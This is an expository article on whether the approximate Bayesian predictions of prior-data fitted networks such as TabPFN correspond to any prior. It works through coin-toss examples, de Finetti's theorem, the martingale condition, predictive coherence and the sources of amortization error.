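# When a neural network's approximate Bayesian predictions match no prior

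## Background: Bayesian prediction and networks trained to imitate it

In Bayesian prediction, a forecaster starts with probabilities for the possible explanations of some data, updates them as observations arrive, and averages the explanations' forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. For most practical problems, this takes too much computation to do exactly. Since about 2019, machine learning researchers have instead trained neural networks on very large numbers of simulated datasets, so that a network can take in a new dataset and produce something close to the Bayesian forecast in one pass. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) are the best-known family of this kind, and as of 2026 they include the strongest general programs for prediction from tables of data.

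A Bayesian derives all forecasts from one set of starting probabilities, called the prior. There may be no single prior that produces all of a network's approximate forecasts, even if each forecast is close to the correct value. It is then unclear whether the network is best described by one prior plus some error, by several priors held together, or by no prior. A coin example can introduce most of the ideas needed to discuss this question.

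### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed probability θ that a forecaster does not know. The forecaster starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over θ that expresses their opinion before the first toss. The uniform prior gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. The *likelihood* is the probability that a coin with bias θ would produce the observed tosses, which is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads. To apply Bayes' theorem, the forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to integrate to one. The result is the *posterior*, the forecaster's distribution over θ given the data.

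What the forecaster usually wants, though, is the next toss and not θ. Each candidate value of θ comes with its own forecast of heads, namely θ itself. Averaging these forecasts, with the posterior as weights, gives the *posterior predictive distribution*. With a uniform prior the average has a closed form (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

P(next toss is heads | k heads in n tosses) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

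The lower integral equals k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! and the upper one equals (k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!, so the forecast simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 2). It is 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after one head, 1/3 after one tail, 3/4 after two heads, and 1/2 after one head and one tail. Five heads in 32 tosses give 6/34, or about 0.18. This is slightly above the observed frequency of 0.16 because the uniform prior has the same effect as two extra tosses, one head and one tail.

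The data available before a prediction are its *context*. A prior determines the prediction in every possible context, including contexts that never come up, so the predictions cannot be chosen independently of one another.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) depends on the number of heads but not their positions. Multiplying the forecasts along a sequence gives the sequence's probability. Heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* if its probability does not depend on the order of its observations, and an infinite sequence exchangeable if this holds for every rearrangement of finitely many of them.

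Exchangeable observations need not be independent. In the coin example, a head raises the probability of another head. If the forecaster treated the tosses as independent, past tosses would carry no information about future ones, and the forecaster could not learn from them. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability is a property of the forecaster's information, not of the physical process. Their example is an urn with white and coloured balls in an unknown proportion. The proportion is fixed and was not chosen at random, but a forecaster who regards the order of the draws as uninformative will assign the same probabilities as if it had been.

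That "as if" is the content of a theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. In words: an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if nature first drew a parameter from a prior and then drew every observation independently given that parameter. For sequences of heads and tails, with k heads among the first n tosses, the formula is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

where π is the prior. The assumption mentions only observable tosses and a symmetry among them, and yet a parameter and a prior come out. Neither is arbitrary. As Fortini and Petrone set out, the running frequency of heads settles down to a limit with probability one, θ is that limit, and π is the forecaster's distribution over where the limit will lie. Only one π will do. For observations richer than coin tosses, an entire probability distribution takes the place of the single number θ, and the theorem otherwise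 reads the same.

The result can fail for finite sequences. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and both are drawn without replacement, the two possible orders are equally likely, so the pair of draws is exchangeable. But no prior over θ reproduces these probabilities. Two whites and two blacks are both impossible, so a prior would have to make θ² and (1 − θ)² both average to zero, which no prior can do.

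De Finetti's theorem also lets a forecaster work backwards from predictions to a prior. If a rule gives a next-step prediction for every context, multiplying those predictions gives a probability for every sequence. If those probabilities make the infinite sequence exchangeable, the theorem guarantees a *representing prior*, whose posterior predictive distributions exactly match the rule's predictions. For example, the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) has the uniform prior as its representing prior, and a forecaster could in principle recover it from the formula alone. Other rules have no representing prior, and a property called the martingale condition helps identify them.

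Some philosophers and statisticians do not require an agent to settle on a single probability distribution. They allow a set of distributions to represent the agent's uncertainty, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens this set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. After a coin lands heads once, a committee of two might give the probability of heads on the next flip as both 2/3, from a uniform prior, and 11/21, from a prior that leans heavily towards fair coins.

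### How training turns a prior into a network

The coin is an unusually easy case. For most priors, the integral that defines the posterior predictive distribution has no closed form, so statisticians approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from the posterior, which can be accurate but very slow. Variational methods replace the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, so their accuracy depends on how closely that family can match the posterior. Both kinds of method must be rerun for each new dataset.

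*Amortized inference* does the heavy computation once, in advance, by training a network that can then be used on all later datasets. This network, called an *amortized predictor*, maps data directly to an approximate posterior predictive distribution. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) gave the training procedure its standard form in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. For the coin, the procedure is as follows.

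1. Draw a task from the prior. Here that means picking a value of θ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a dataset from the task, say ten tosses of a coin with that θ.
3. Hide one of the outcomes and give the network the others as its context.
4. Read off the probability q that the network assigned to the outcome that really occurred, and charge it the log loss, −log q. A confident wrong forecast costs a great deal.
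5. Adjust the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 1 with a new coin.

The network learns to make Bayesian forecasts because of how the simulator produces its data, even though no one computes a posterior or tells the network what θ was. Among the simulated cases whose context is a single head, coins with a high θ are over-represented, since a coin shows a head on its first toss with probability θ. The hidden toss in these cases is therefore heads two times in three, which is exactly the posterior predictive probability. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such training data as filtered by Bayes' rule, meaning that the data already reflect the updating and the network only has to match frequencies.

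Log loss rewards it for matching them. In the single-head context, a network that outputs 2/3 pays 0.637 on average (with natural logarithms) and one that outputs 0.6 pays 0.646. The gap of about 0.009 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Müller and colleagues proved the general version. Write D for the context, x for the inputs of the case to be predicted, p for the exact posterior predictive distribution and q for the network's output. Then

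average log loss = average of KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) ) + a constant

with both averages over datasets drawn from the training prior. The constant is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian, and no network can reduce it. The other term is the *amortization error*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the network reproduces the exact answer (strictly, in all contexts except a collection with probability zero). Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, states the same fact as an optimisation: of all the functions that turn a dataset into probabilities, the posterior predictive distribution has the highest expected log likelihood.

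An ideal network would thus have a representing prior, the one that the programmers built into the simulator. Müller and colleagues' version of the guarantee requires that some setting of the network's weights give the exact posterior predictive distribution. Nagler expects that real networks normally have no such setting.

Tables of data need one more ingredient. Each observation is now a pair, with inputs x (a patient's age and blood pressure, for instance) and an outcome y, and the task t is the whole relationship between them. The prediction becomes

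p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

which has the structure of the coin formula, with t in place of θ. Nagler points out an assumption in it that PFN designers tend to leave unspoken. The prior must treat the distribution of the inputs and the relationship between input and outcome as separate matters. Otherwise the mere arrival of a new patient, with no outcome attached, would be evidence about the relationship.

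### From coin predictors to TabPFN

Ortega and colleagues, at DeepMind, came to the idea from meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. They demonstrated it with this same coin, using a small recurrent network that takes in one toss at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained the network on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. The exact predictor needs only two numbers, the heads and the tails so far, so its possible states form a grid on which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point. When the researchers plotted the trained network's memory states, they found a very similar grid. A year later, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared networks with exact Bayesian solutions on a wider set of prediction and gambling tasks. They found that the two behaved alike and computed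 in similar ways, in that one system could approximately simulate the other.

Müller and colleagues coined the name PFN in 2021 and moved the method to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They left out the component that marks position in a sequence, so shuffling the context doesn't change the output. To test how closely a PFN could approximate Bayesian prediction, they first chose a prior with an exact solution, a Gaussian process (a standard prior over smooth functions). The PFN's predicted means and confidence intervals were virtually indistinguishable from the true ones. They then made the process's settings uncertain as well, which removes the exact solution. The PFN achieved a lower loss than the two usual approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

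More recently, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a transformer on coin tosses with a uniform prior and then tried to recover that prior from the network alone. They repeatedly let the network continue a sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, and recorded the final frequency of heads each time. By de Finetti's theorem, the long-run frequency represents θ, so the distribution of these frequencies shows the network's implied distribution over θ. It was close to uniform when the sequences started from no tosses, and closely followed the exact posterior when they started from five heads in 32 tosses. These results are encouraging, but the method relies on the network's own sequences being at least roughly exchangeable in the long run, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet prove this for a trained transformer.

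Priors used in practice are much more complex than those for coins. A PFN requires only a program that simulates datasets, and TabPFN, the leading PFN for tables, uses an elaborate one. According to *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the program builds a random graph of causes and effects, with random functions and noise at the nodes, and uses the values at some of the nodes as the columns of a table. No traditional method could approximate the posterior for such a prior, so there is no exact answer to compare TabPFN's output with.

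The approach has done very well commercially and technically. The German software company SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs, TabPFN's maker, in July 2026 and is investing more than €1 billion in it over four years, according to Stan (2026), in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots*. The first TabPFN handled tables of 1,000 rows and 100 columns. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced a version that handles a million rows and 6,000 columns, and a member of the 3.5 family came first on each of the seven benchmarks in the report. Amazon's *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) presents another network trained only on synthetic data, which surpassed the previous TabPFN by a wide margin and matched the tabular models of Google and LG. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still lead on very large tables, and on tables where the cases to be predicted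 come from a later period or a different group than the known ones.

Prior Labs adjusted TabPFN-3.5's simulator towards kinds of table on which earlier models had done badly, including tables whose test cases come from a group absent from the training rows. In that sense, the prior is more an engineering choice made for performance than a statement of anyone's opinion, and it now covers data for which plain exchangeability between known and new cases fails. By default, the program combines the outputs of eight passes of the network, each on a differently permuted version of the dataset. If the permutations don't affect the prior, exact Bayesian predictions would be the same all eight times, and combining them would change nothing.

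## What it means for predictions to match no prior

Even when a network's predictions match no prior, they still define a joint distribution over the sequences being predicted. Suppose a rule gives an arbitrary probability of heads after every possible run of earlier coin tosses. The probabilities of heads and tails add up to one at every step, so multiplying them along each sequence gives probabilities that add up to one over all sequences of a given length. These products define a joint distribution, and conditioning it on any history gives back the rule's forecast. A theorem of the mathematician Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea extends this result to infinite sequences and to observations richer than coin tosses. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) build on the theorem in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, where the forecaster is free to choose any set of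 next-step predictions and each set determines exactly one distribution.

Aswadi and colleagues apply the theorem to trained transformers. The network's next-step outputs determine one joint distribution, whatever weights training ends with. The outputs therefore cannot be inconsistent with one another when they are read in a single order, from the first observation to the last.

Berti and colleagues go further and regard a forecaster who picks predictions directly as Bayesian, whatever distribution results. In that sense, every sequential predictor is Bayesian. Its prior can put all the weight on the joint distribution that the prediction rule defines, but this prior is empty because it contains no unknown quantity to learn about from the data. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2024), in *Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning*, call an algorithm implicitly Bayesian if it makes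 the same predictions as some Bayesian model. How strict this definition is depends on which models count. For a PFN, the natural choice is the kind of model that generated its training data, with an unknown task and observations that are independent once the task is known. A representing prior is a prior for a model of this kind.

A network's predictions can fail to match any prior in two ways. There may be no exchangeable distribution with those predictions, in which case no prior represents them. Or the network may give one answer when it makes a prediction directly and another when the same prediction is computed by averaging over possible new data, in which case no joint distribution, exchangeable or not, fits all of its outputs.

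### A coin rule with one number changed

Suppose we change one forecast of the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), which comes from the uniform prior, so that the probability of heads after one head is 0.70 instead of 0.667. All other forecasts stay the same, including the probability of 1/3 for heads after one tail. A network could easily make an error of this size, which adds only about 0.0026 to the expected log loss after one head.

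The probability of heads-tails is now 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.150, and that of tails-heads is 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.167. Under any prior over θ, both would equal the prior average of θ(1 − θ). Since they differ, no prior gives these predictions.

The inaccuracy of the 0.70 forecast does not by itself rule out a matching prior. Suppose the network made an equal error after one tail, forecasting 0.30. Its amortization error on the second toss would double, but heads-tails and tails-heads would both have probability 0.15. These forecasts match a prior that puts somewhat more weight than the uniform prior on very biased coins and predicts heads with probability (k + 0.75)/(n + 1.5) after k heads in n tosses. If the later forecasts also follow that rule, the less accurate network has a representing prior and the more accurate one does not. A representing prior exists only if the errors are consistent with one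 another, which the amortization error does not measure.

The changed forecast also affects the overall probability of heads on the second toss. Averaged over the two possible first tosses, it is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.517. If a user asks for forecasts before either toss, a model that tracks position could output 0.500 for the first and 0.517 for the second. These forecasts would be odd for a coin but consistent, because they match the joint distribution defined by the rule. A model that ignores position must give the same forecast for both tosses, 0.500. Only the second model gives two different forecasts for the second toss, 0.500 when asked directly and 0.517 when its forecasts are averaged over the first toss.

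PFNs ignore position by design, so this second problem can arise for them. It may seem that a network that disregards the order of its context must at least be exchangeable, but it need not be. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

1. The prediction in any context does not depend on the order of the observations in it.
2. Given any context, the next two observations have the same joint probability when their values trade places.

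The changed coin rule meets condition 1 everywhere, because its forecasts depend only on the counts of heads and tails, but it breaks condition 2 before the first toss. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, found that the designers of several transformers had confused the two conditions. The designers made the network's attention ignore the order of the context and assumed that exchangeability followed, but Mittal and colleagues proved that it doesn't. In their synthetic tests, these designs performed worse than an ordinary transformer that reads its context from left to right.

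The same gap appears in neural processes, a related family of networks that learn to predict an unknown function from some of its values. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) presents a model whose predictions do not depend on the order of its context or targets, but its architecture does not guarantee that its answers to different queries agree with each other. Training encourages agreement, because each training example comes from a single function, but does not guarantee it either.

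### The martingale condition

An exact Bayesian forecaster does not expect their forecast to move in any particular direction. With the uniform prior the forecast after one head is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is where it began. In general, write Pₙ(A) for the probability that the next observation falls in a set A, given the first n. The *martingale condition* is

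E[ Pₙ₊₁(A) | x₁, …, xₙ ] = Pₙ(A)

for every context and every A, where the average runs over the next observation, drawn from Pₙ itself. (A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is always its present one, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.) The changed coin rule fails this before the first toss, because its forecast starts at 0.500 and moves to 0.517 on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the condition with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The model can predict a given patient's outcome directly, or it can first generate outcomes for other missing patients, add these to the context, and then predict. The generated outcomes contain no information that the model didn't already have. If the second route gives a different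 answer on average, the model has invented evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. Müller and colleagues apply the same comparison to PFNs, where the two routes should at least roughly agree because both approximate the same posterior predictive distribution. They can't be expected to agree exactly, and *PFN-TS* (2026) notes that they don't for TabPFN or its competitor TabICL.

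The requirement that the new data come from the rule's own predictions is easy to overlook. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*, describe a rule whose forecast probability of heads starts at 0.5. The forecast rises by 1/8 if the first toss is heads or falls by 1/8 if it is tails, then moves by 1/16 for the second toss, and so on. If the tosses come from a fair coin, the forecast stays the same on average. If the tosses come from the rule itself, the forecast after one head is 0.625, so another rise is more likely than a fall, and the average next forecast is 0.641. Polson and Zantedeschi mistakenly claim that the forecast stays the same on average in this case too.

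There is an equivalent way to state the condition. A sequence is *conditionally identically distributed* (c.i.d.) if, given the observations so far, every later observation has the same distribution. The next patient and the fiftieth from now then get the same forecast today. Exchangeable sequences all have this property, but some sequences that have it are not exchangeable. Here is a coin rule of that kind:

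| Tosses so far | Probability of this start | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| T | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| HH | 0.35 | 0.764 |
| HT | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| TH | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| TT | 0.35 | 0.236 |

In every row that has a continuation in the table, the forecast equals the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that could follow it. After a head, for instance, 0.7 × 0.764 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.7, up to rounding. Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely, but they lead to different forecasts, 0.55 and 0.45, because the first toss keeps more influence than the second. With a prior over θ, one head and one tail would give the same posterior, and so the same forecast, in either order. Therefore no prior over θ can produce these forecasts, even though they satisfy the martingale condition.

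Such a rule lacks stationarity. Fortini and Petrone note that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is both c.i.d. and stationary, meaning that shifting the whole sequence by one place leaves its probabilities unchanged. In the table, tosses one and two are both heads with probability 0.35, but tosses two and three are both heads with probability 0.335. Under the rule, the process changes over time, though in a restricted way, since each toss on its own still has probability 0.5 of heads.

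Rules like this have practical uses. Berti and colleagues give the example of exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method in which each new forecast is a fixed blend of the previous forecast and the latest observation. With 60% weight on the old forecast, a head moves the forecast probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.7, and a tail after that moves it to 0.42. A tail followed by a head gives 0.58 instead. Order matters because recent tosses count for more, yet the method is c.i.d. Someone who suspects that older data is becoming outdated might well prefer it to any exchangeable rule.

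A c.i.d. rule does acquire something like a prior in the long run. Fortini and Petrone explain that its forecasts and the running frequencies each converge to a limit, and that the sequence eventually becomes approximately exchangeable. Suppose the rule in the table keeps its forecast fixed after the second toss. From the third toss on, the sequence behaves exactly like tosses of a coin picked at random from four, with biases of 0.764, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.236, using the probabilities in the table's middle column. But this distribution over coins doesn't reproduce the early forecasts. Used as a prior, it would give heads a probability of about 0.60 after one head, whereas the rule gives 0.7.

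For a coin predictor that ignores order, the martingale condition is much more powerful. Let p be the forecast in some context, and let a and b be the forecasts after one more head and one more tail. The condition is p = pa + (1 − p)b. Subtracting pa from both sides gives

p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b

The left side is the probability of heads then tails, and the right side is the probability of tails then heads. This equation is condition 2 of Fortini and Petrone. An order-blind coin predictor that satisfies the martingale condition in every context, however long, is therefore exchangeable and has a representing prior. With three or more possible outcomes this step fails, because two observations can have the same individual distribution even when swapping them changes their joint distribution.

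Even for exchangeable sequences, the martingale condition and the current forecast don't determine the probability of longer runs. Polson and Zantedeschi give the example of machine components that each fail with probability 0.1, according to the current forecast. If the forecaster is sure that the failure rate is 0.1, the chance that the next four all fail is 0.0001. If the forecaster thinks the rate is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal probability, the chance is about 0.00065. Both cases satisfy the martingale condition and give the same forecast for one component, but forecasts for longer runs depend on the spread of the posterior as well as its mean. A complete prediction rule would distinguish the two cases, since multiplying its successive forecasts gives the probability of any run, but a user who sees only the current output can't tell them apart.

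### A rule that works for six tosses and no more

As with the urn of two balls, a finite sequence can be exchangeable and still have no prior behind it. This matters for networks because people examine them on contexts of limited length, where predictions can appear to come from a prior even when they don't. For example, a rule could give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.4 after one head, and 0.6 after one tail. Heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 0.3, so the rule is exchangeable over two tosses. The average forecast for the second toss is 0.5, the same as the first forecast, so the martingale condition holds before the first toss.

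However, no prior over a coin's bias θ can produce these predictions. Under any prior, the probability of two heads is the average of θ², which is at least the square of the average of θ. That square is 0.25 here, but the rule gives two heads a probability of only 0.2. Under the rule, a head makes the next head less likely, whereas uncertainty about a coin's bias can only make it more likely or leave it unchanged. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, cite the general requirement that if an exchangeable sequence of numbers can continue forever, no two of them can have a negative covariance.

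These forecasts match draws without replacement from a larger urn, with three white balls (heads) and three black ones (tails). After a white ball, two of the remaining five are white, which gives 0.4. The rule can therefore stay exchangeable for six tosses, but not for seven. Each toss has a variance of 0.25 and each pair a covariance of −0.05, so the number of heads in seven tosses would have a variance of 7 × 0.25 − 42 × 0.05 = −0.35, which is impossible. A network with these outputs would have to break one of Fortini and Petrone's conditions somewhere in its longer contexts, even though it would pass a test on pairs of tosses.

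Konstantopoulos and Yuan also discuss keeping the formula by allowing negative weights. Every finite exchangeable sequence is then a mixture of independent draws. For the two tosses here, a weight of 1.2 on a fair coin, −0.1 on a coin that always lands heads and −0.1 on one that always lands tails gives all four probabilities correctly. But probabilities cannot be negative, so these weights are not a prior.

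The problem shrinks as the possible continuation gets longer. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts a result of the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. If k exchangeable tosses can be extended to n exchangeable tosses, their distribution is within 4k/n of some mixture of coins in variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. For two draws from an urn of 2,000 balls, the bound is 0.004. For the urn of six, it exceeds one and is no help. A predictor that behaves exchangeably over very long sequences therefore gives short sequences probabilities close to those implied by some prior.

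### Predictive coherence

Of the three rules so far, only the changed coin rule makes forecasts that drift under its own updates. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) bases a general definition on this drift. The definition doesn't require exchangeability, a parameter or a prior, and it applies to any procedure that makes predictions and has a fixed way of updating them.

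The definition starts from a context, a *target* Y that the procedure will predict, and an *update* Z, meaning one or more observations that will arrive before it predicts Y again. For a table of patients, Y might be the outcome of one particular patient and Z the outcomes of three others whose details are already known. The procedure supplies three things:

- P(y), its *current predictive* for the target;
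- R(z), its current prediction for the update, built up one observation at a time if Z contains several;
- P(y; z), its prediction for the target once it has updated on z.

Averaging the updated predictions, with the procedure's own probabilities for the update as weights, gives the *expected future predictive*:

Q(y) = Σ R(z) P(y; z), summed over all possible values of z

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. *Predictive coherence* means that P equals Q. For the order-blind form of the changed coin rule, with the second toss as target and the first as update, heads has probability 0.500 under P and 0.517 under Q.

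If P and Q differ, no joint distribution fits the procedure. Suppose some joint distribution J over Y and Z did fit. Its probabilities for Z would be R(z), and its conditional probabilities for Y given Z = z would be P(y; z), so it would assign each pair (y, z) the probability R(z) P(y; z). Adding these up over z gives J's probability for y alone, which is Q(y) by definition. But J must also give y its current probability, P(y), which differs from Q(y) for at least one y, so J can't exist. Conversely, if P and Q are equal, the products R(z) P(y; z) form a joint distribution that fits all three parts.

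The proof assumes nothing about the form of J, which need not be exchangeable or come from a prior and a likelihood. Incoherence is therefore a more serious defect than the lack of a representing prior. The rule in the table and the rule based on the urn have no representing prior, but each corresponds to a joint distribution, and conditioning on that distribution is coherent. An incoherent procedure corresponds to no joint distribution, and a bookmaker can arrange a sure loss for an agent that treats all of the procedure's predictions as fair prices. The definition doesn't identify which prediction is wrong. Judged by the uniform prior, the direct forecast of 0.500 is right and the forecast after a head is wrong, but P and Q alone are not enough to determine this.

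Coherence also doesn't ensure good predictions. Reason and colleagues point out that exact conditioning is coherent even when the model is badly wrong.

### Why coherence is local

A procedure can be coherent in one context and incoherent in another. The changed coin rule alters a single number, which makes the current forecast differ from the expected next forecast in exactly two contexts. Before any toss, the current forecast is 0.500 and the expected next forecast is 0.517. After one head, the current forecast is 0.70, but the next forecast will be either 3/4 or 1/2, with an expected value of 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. After one tail, and in every longer context, the rule matches the exact Bayesian one and is coherent, so a test limited to contexts of two or more tosses would not detect the incoherence.

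The disagreement also depends on the size of the update. Suppose the procedure sees the first two tosses before predicting the third. Starting from no data, the expected future predictive is then 0.504, much closer to 0.500 than the 0.517 from updating on one toss. The forecast drifts upwards at the first toss and, if that toss is heads, downwards at the second, so most of the discrepancy cancels. A different pattern of errors could make the drifts add up instead, so the disagreement after a short update doesn't reliably indicate the disagreement after a long one.

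Coherence can vary in many more ways with tables of data, because the target and each observation in the update have their own inputs. A medical model might be coherent for young patients but not old ones, or with new data from one hospital but not another. If the update contains several patients, the order in which the model simulates their outcomes can also matter. Reason and colleagues call a procedure *globally coherent* only if the equality holds for every admissible context, target and update. They regard the narrower, local property as both a limitation and an advantage, since incoherence in situations that never arise need not harm the model's users.

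If a prior represented the network's predictions, those predictions would come from exact conditioning on one joint distribution, so every local equality would hold. If even one equality genuinely fails in any context, no such prior exists.

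## How limited capacity and training produce the errors

Standard PFN training lowers the network's average distance from the exact posterior predictive distribution, but it doesn't check whether the network's predictions satisfy these equalities. A network can get very close to that distribution on average while its predictions in some contexts are badly inconsistent with its predictions in the contexts that follow them.

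### The loss treats each context separately

The link between log loss and distance takes only a few lines to derive. Fix a context D and the inputs x of the case to be predicted. Among all the simulated cases that share this D and x, the hidden outcome y follows the exact posterior predictive distribution p, because the simulator drew the task from the prior before it drew the data. If the network outputs q, its loss on one outcome is

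−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log [p(y)/q(y)]

Averaging over y, with weights p(y), turns the first term on the right into the entropy of p, which is the loss of the exact predictor. The other term becomes KL(p ‖ q). Subtracting the exact predictor's loss and averaging over contexts gives

excess log loss = Σ w(c) KL(p_c ‖ q_c), summed over all contexts c

where w(c) is the probability of context c under the training prior (counting x as part of the context). This excess is the amortization error. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove the identity for any distribution of tasks, so the best possible predictor for a given mix of tasks is always the exact Bayesian one for that mix. Squared loss has a close counterpart. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a network's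 squared error into its average squared distance from the exact posterior mean and a remainder that no network can reduce.

Each term of the sum depends on the prediction in one context c, and no term compares that prediction with those in the contexts that extend c by another observation. If the sum is zero, every prediction is exact, so the predictions are coherent. A small but nonzero sum limits the average size of the errors but does not guarantee that the predictions are coherent across contexts.

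For a coin predictor, the effect of the errors on coherence has a simple formula. Let q be the network's current forecast of heads and e its error (the forecast minus the exact value). Let e_H and e_T be its errors after one more head and one more tail, and let g be the amount by which the exact forecast after a head exceeds the one after a tail. Then

expected next forecast − current forecast = q e_H + (1 − q) e_T − (1 − g) e

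Suppose ten tosses have given five heads, so the exact forecast is 0.5, and the network forecasts 0.53. If its forecast will also be 0.03 too high after the next toss, whichever way the coin lands, the expected change in its forecast is only 0.002. If its forecast will instead be 0.03 too low, the expected change is −0.058. The log loss over these contexts is exactly the same in both cases.

Rare contexts leave room for much larger failures. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads in 998 tosses is equally likely, so 499 heads has a probability of 1/999, or about 0.001. The exact forecast is then 500/1000 = 0.5. If an order-blind network forecasts 0.9, the divergence is

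0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

Suppose a network is trained to forecast tosses of coins whose probabilities of heads are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After 499 heads in 998 tosses, it forecasts heads with probability 0.90 instead of the correct 0.50, but all its other forecasts are exact. The error adds 0.51 nats to the expected loss in that context (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural). It adds only 0.0005 nats to the average loss over datasets of this length, and less if training includes other lengths. Coherence requires the current forecast to equal the expected next forecast. In the faulty context, the current forecast is 0.90, but the next will be about 0.50 whatever happens. One toss earlier, after 499 heads in 997 tosses, the current forecast is 0.50 and the expected next forecast is 0.70, because a tail would lead to the faulty context.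 The same mismatch occurs after 498 heads in 997 tosses, when a head would lead there. The single error therefore makes the network incoherent in three contexts.

A limit on the divergence that held in every context would rule this out. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that a coin forecast is within √(ε/2) of the exact one if the divergence is at most ε. If that holds now and after either outcome of the next toss, the expected change in the forecast is at most √(2ε), or about 0.03 for ε = 0.0005. But training limits only the average divergence across contexts. Luo (2026) proves a related result in *SelectPFN* for a PFN that reports which columns of a table matter. Good average performance over the prior does not by itself guarantee that the PFN selects columns reliably for any particular true relationship.

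### Three parts of the amortization error

Hülskamp and colleagues divide the amortization error of a network trained on M simulated datasets into three parts, which add up to the whole.

| Part | The gap it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | From the exact predictions to those of the best weights the network could have | A larger or better-designed network |
| Estimation error | From the best weights to the weights that best fit the M datasets | More training datasets |
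| Optimization error | From the best-fitting weights to the weights that training reaches | Better optimization, though more training or a larger network may not help |

Estimation error should be the easiest to remove, since a simulator can supply as many datasets as the computing budget allows. Nagler expects the error in the weights to shrink in proportion to 1/√M. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of that error, so the excess loss should shrink in proportion to 1/M. Nagler also notes that large PFNs are usually trained on each simulated dataset only once and never reach the minimum, so some optimization error is normal.

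Capacity and data also interact. For a simplified transformer that averages over the features of its examples, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected squared distance from the exact predictor is at most of the order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network learns, N the number of training sequences and p their length, while α and d describe the smoothness of the exact predictor and the dimension of the data. A larger m lowers the first term, which is the approximation error, but raises the second, so extra capacity pays off only with enough data. Wakayama and Suzuki then trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which the exact answer has a closed form. A curve based on both N and p explained 91% of the variation in the distance from exact Bayes, while curves based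 on either alone explained 3% or less.

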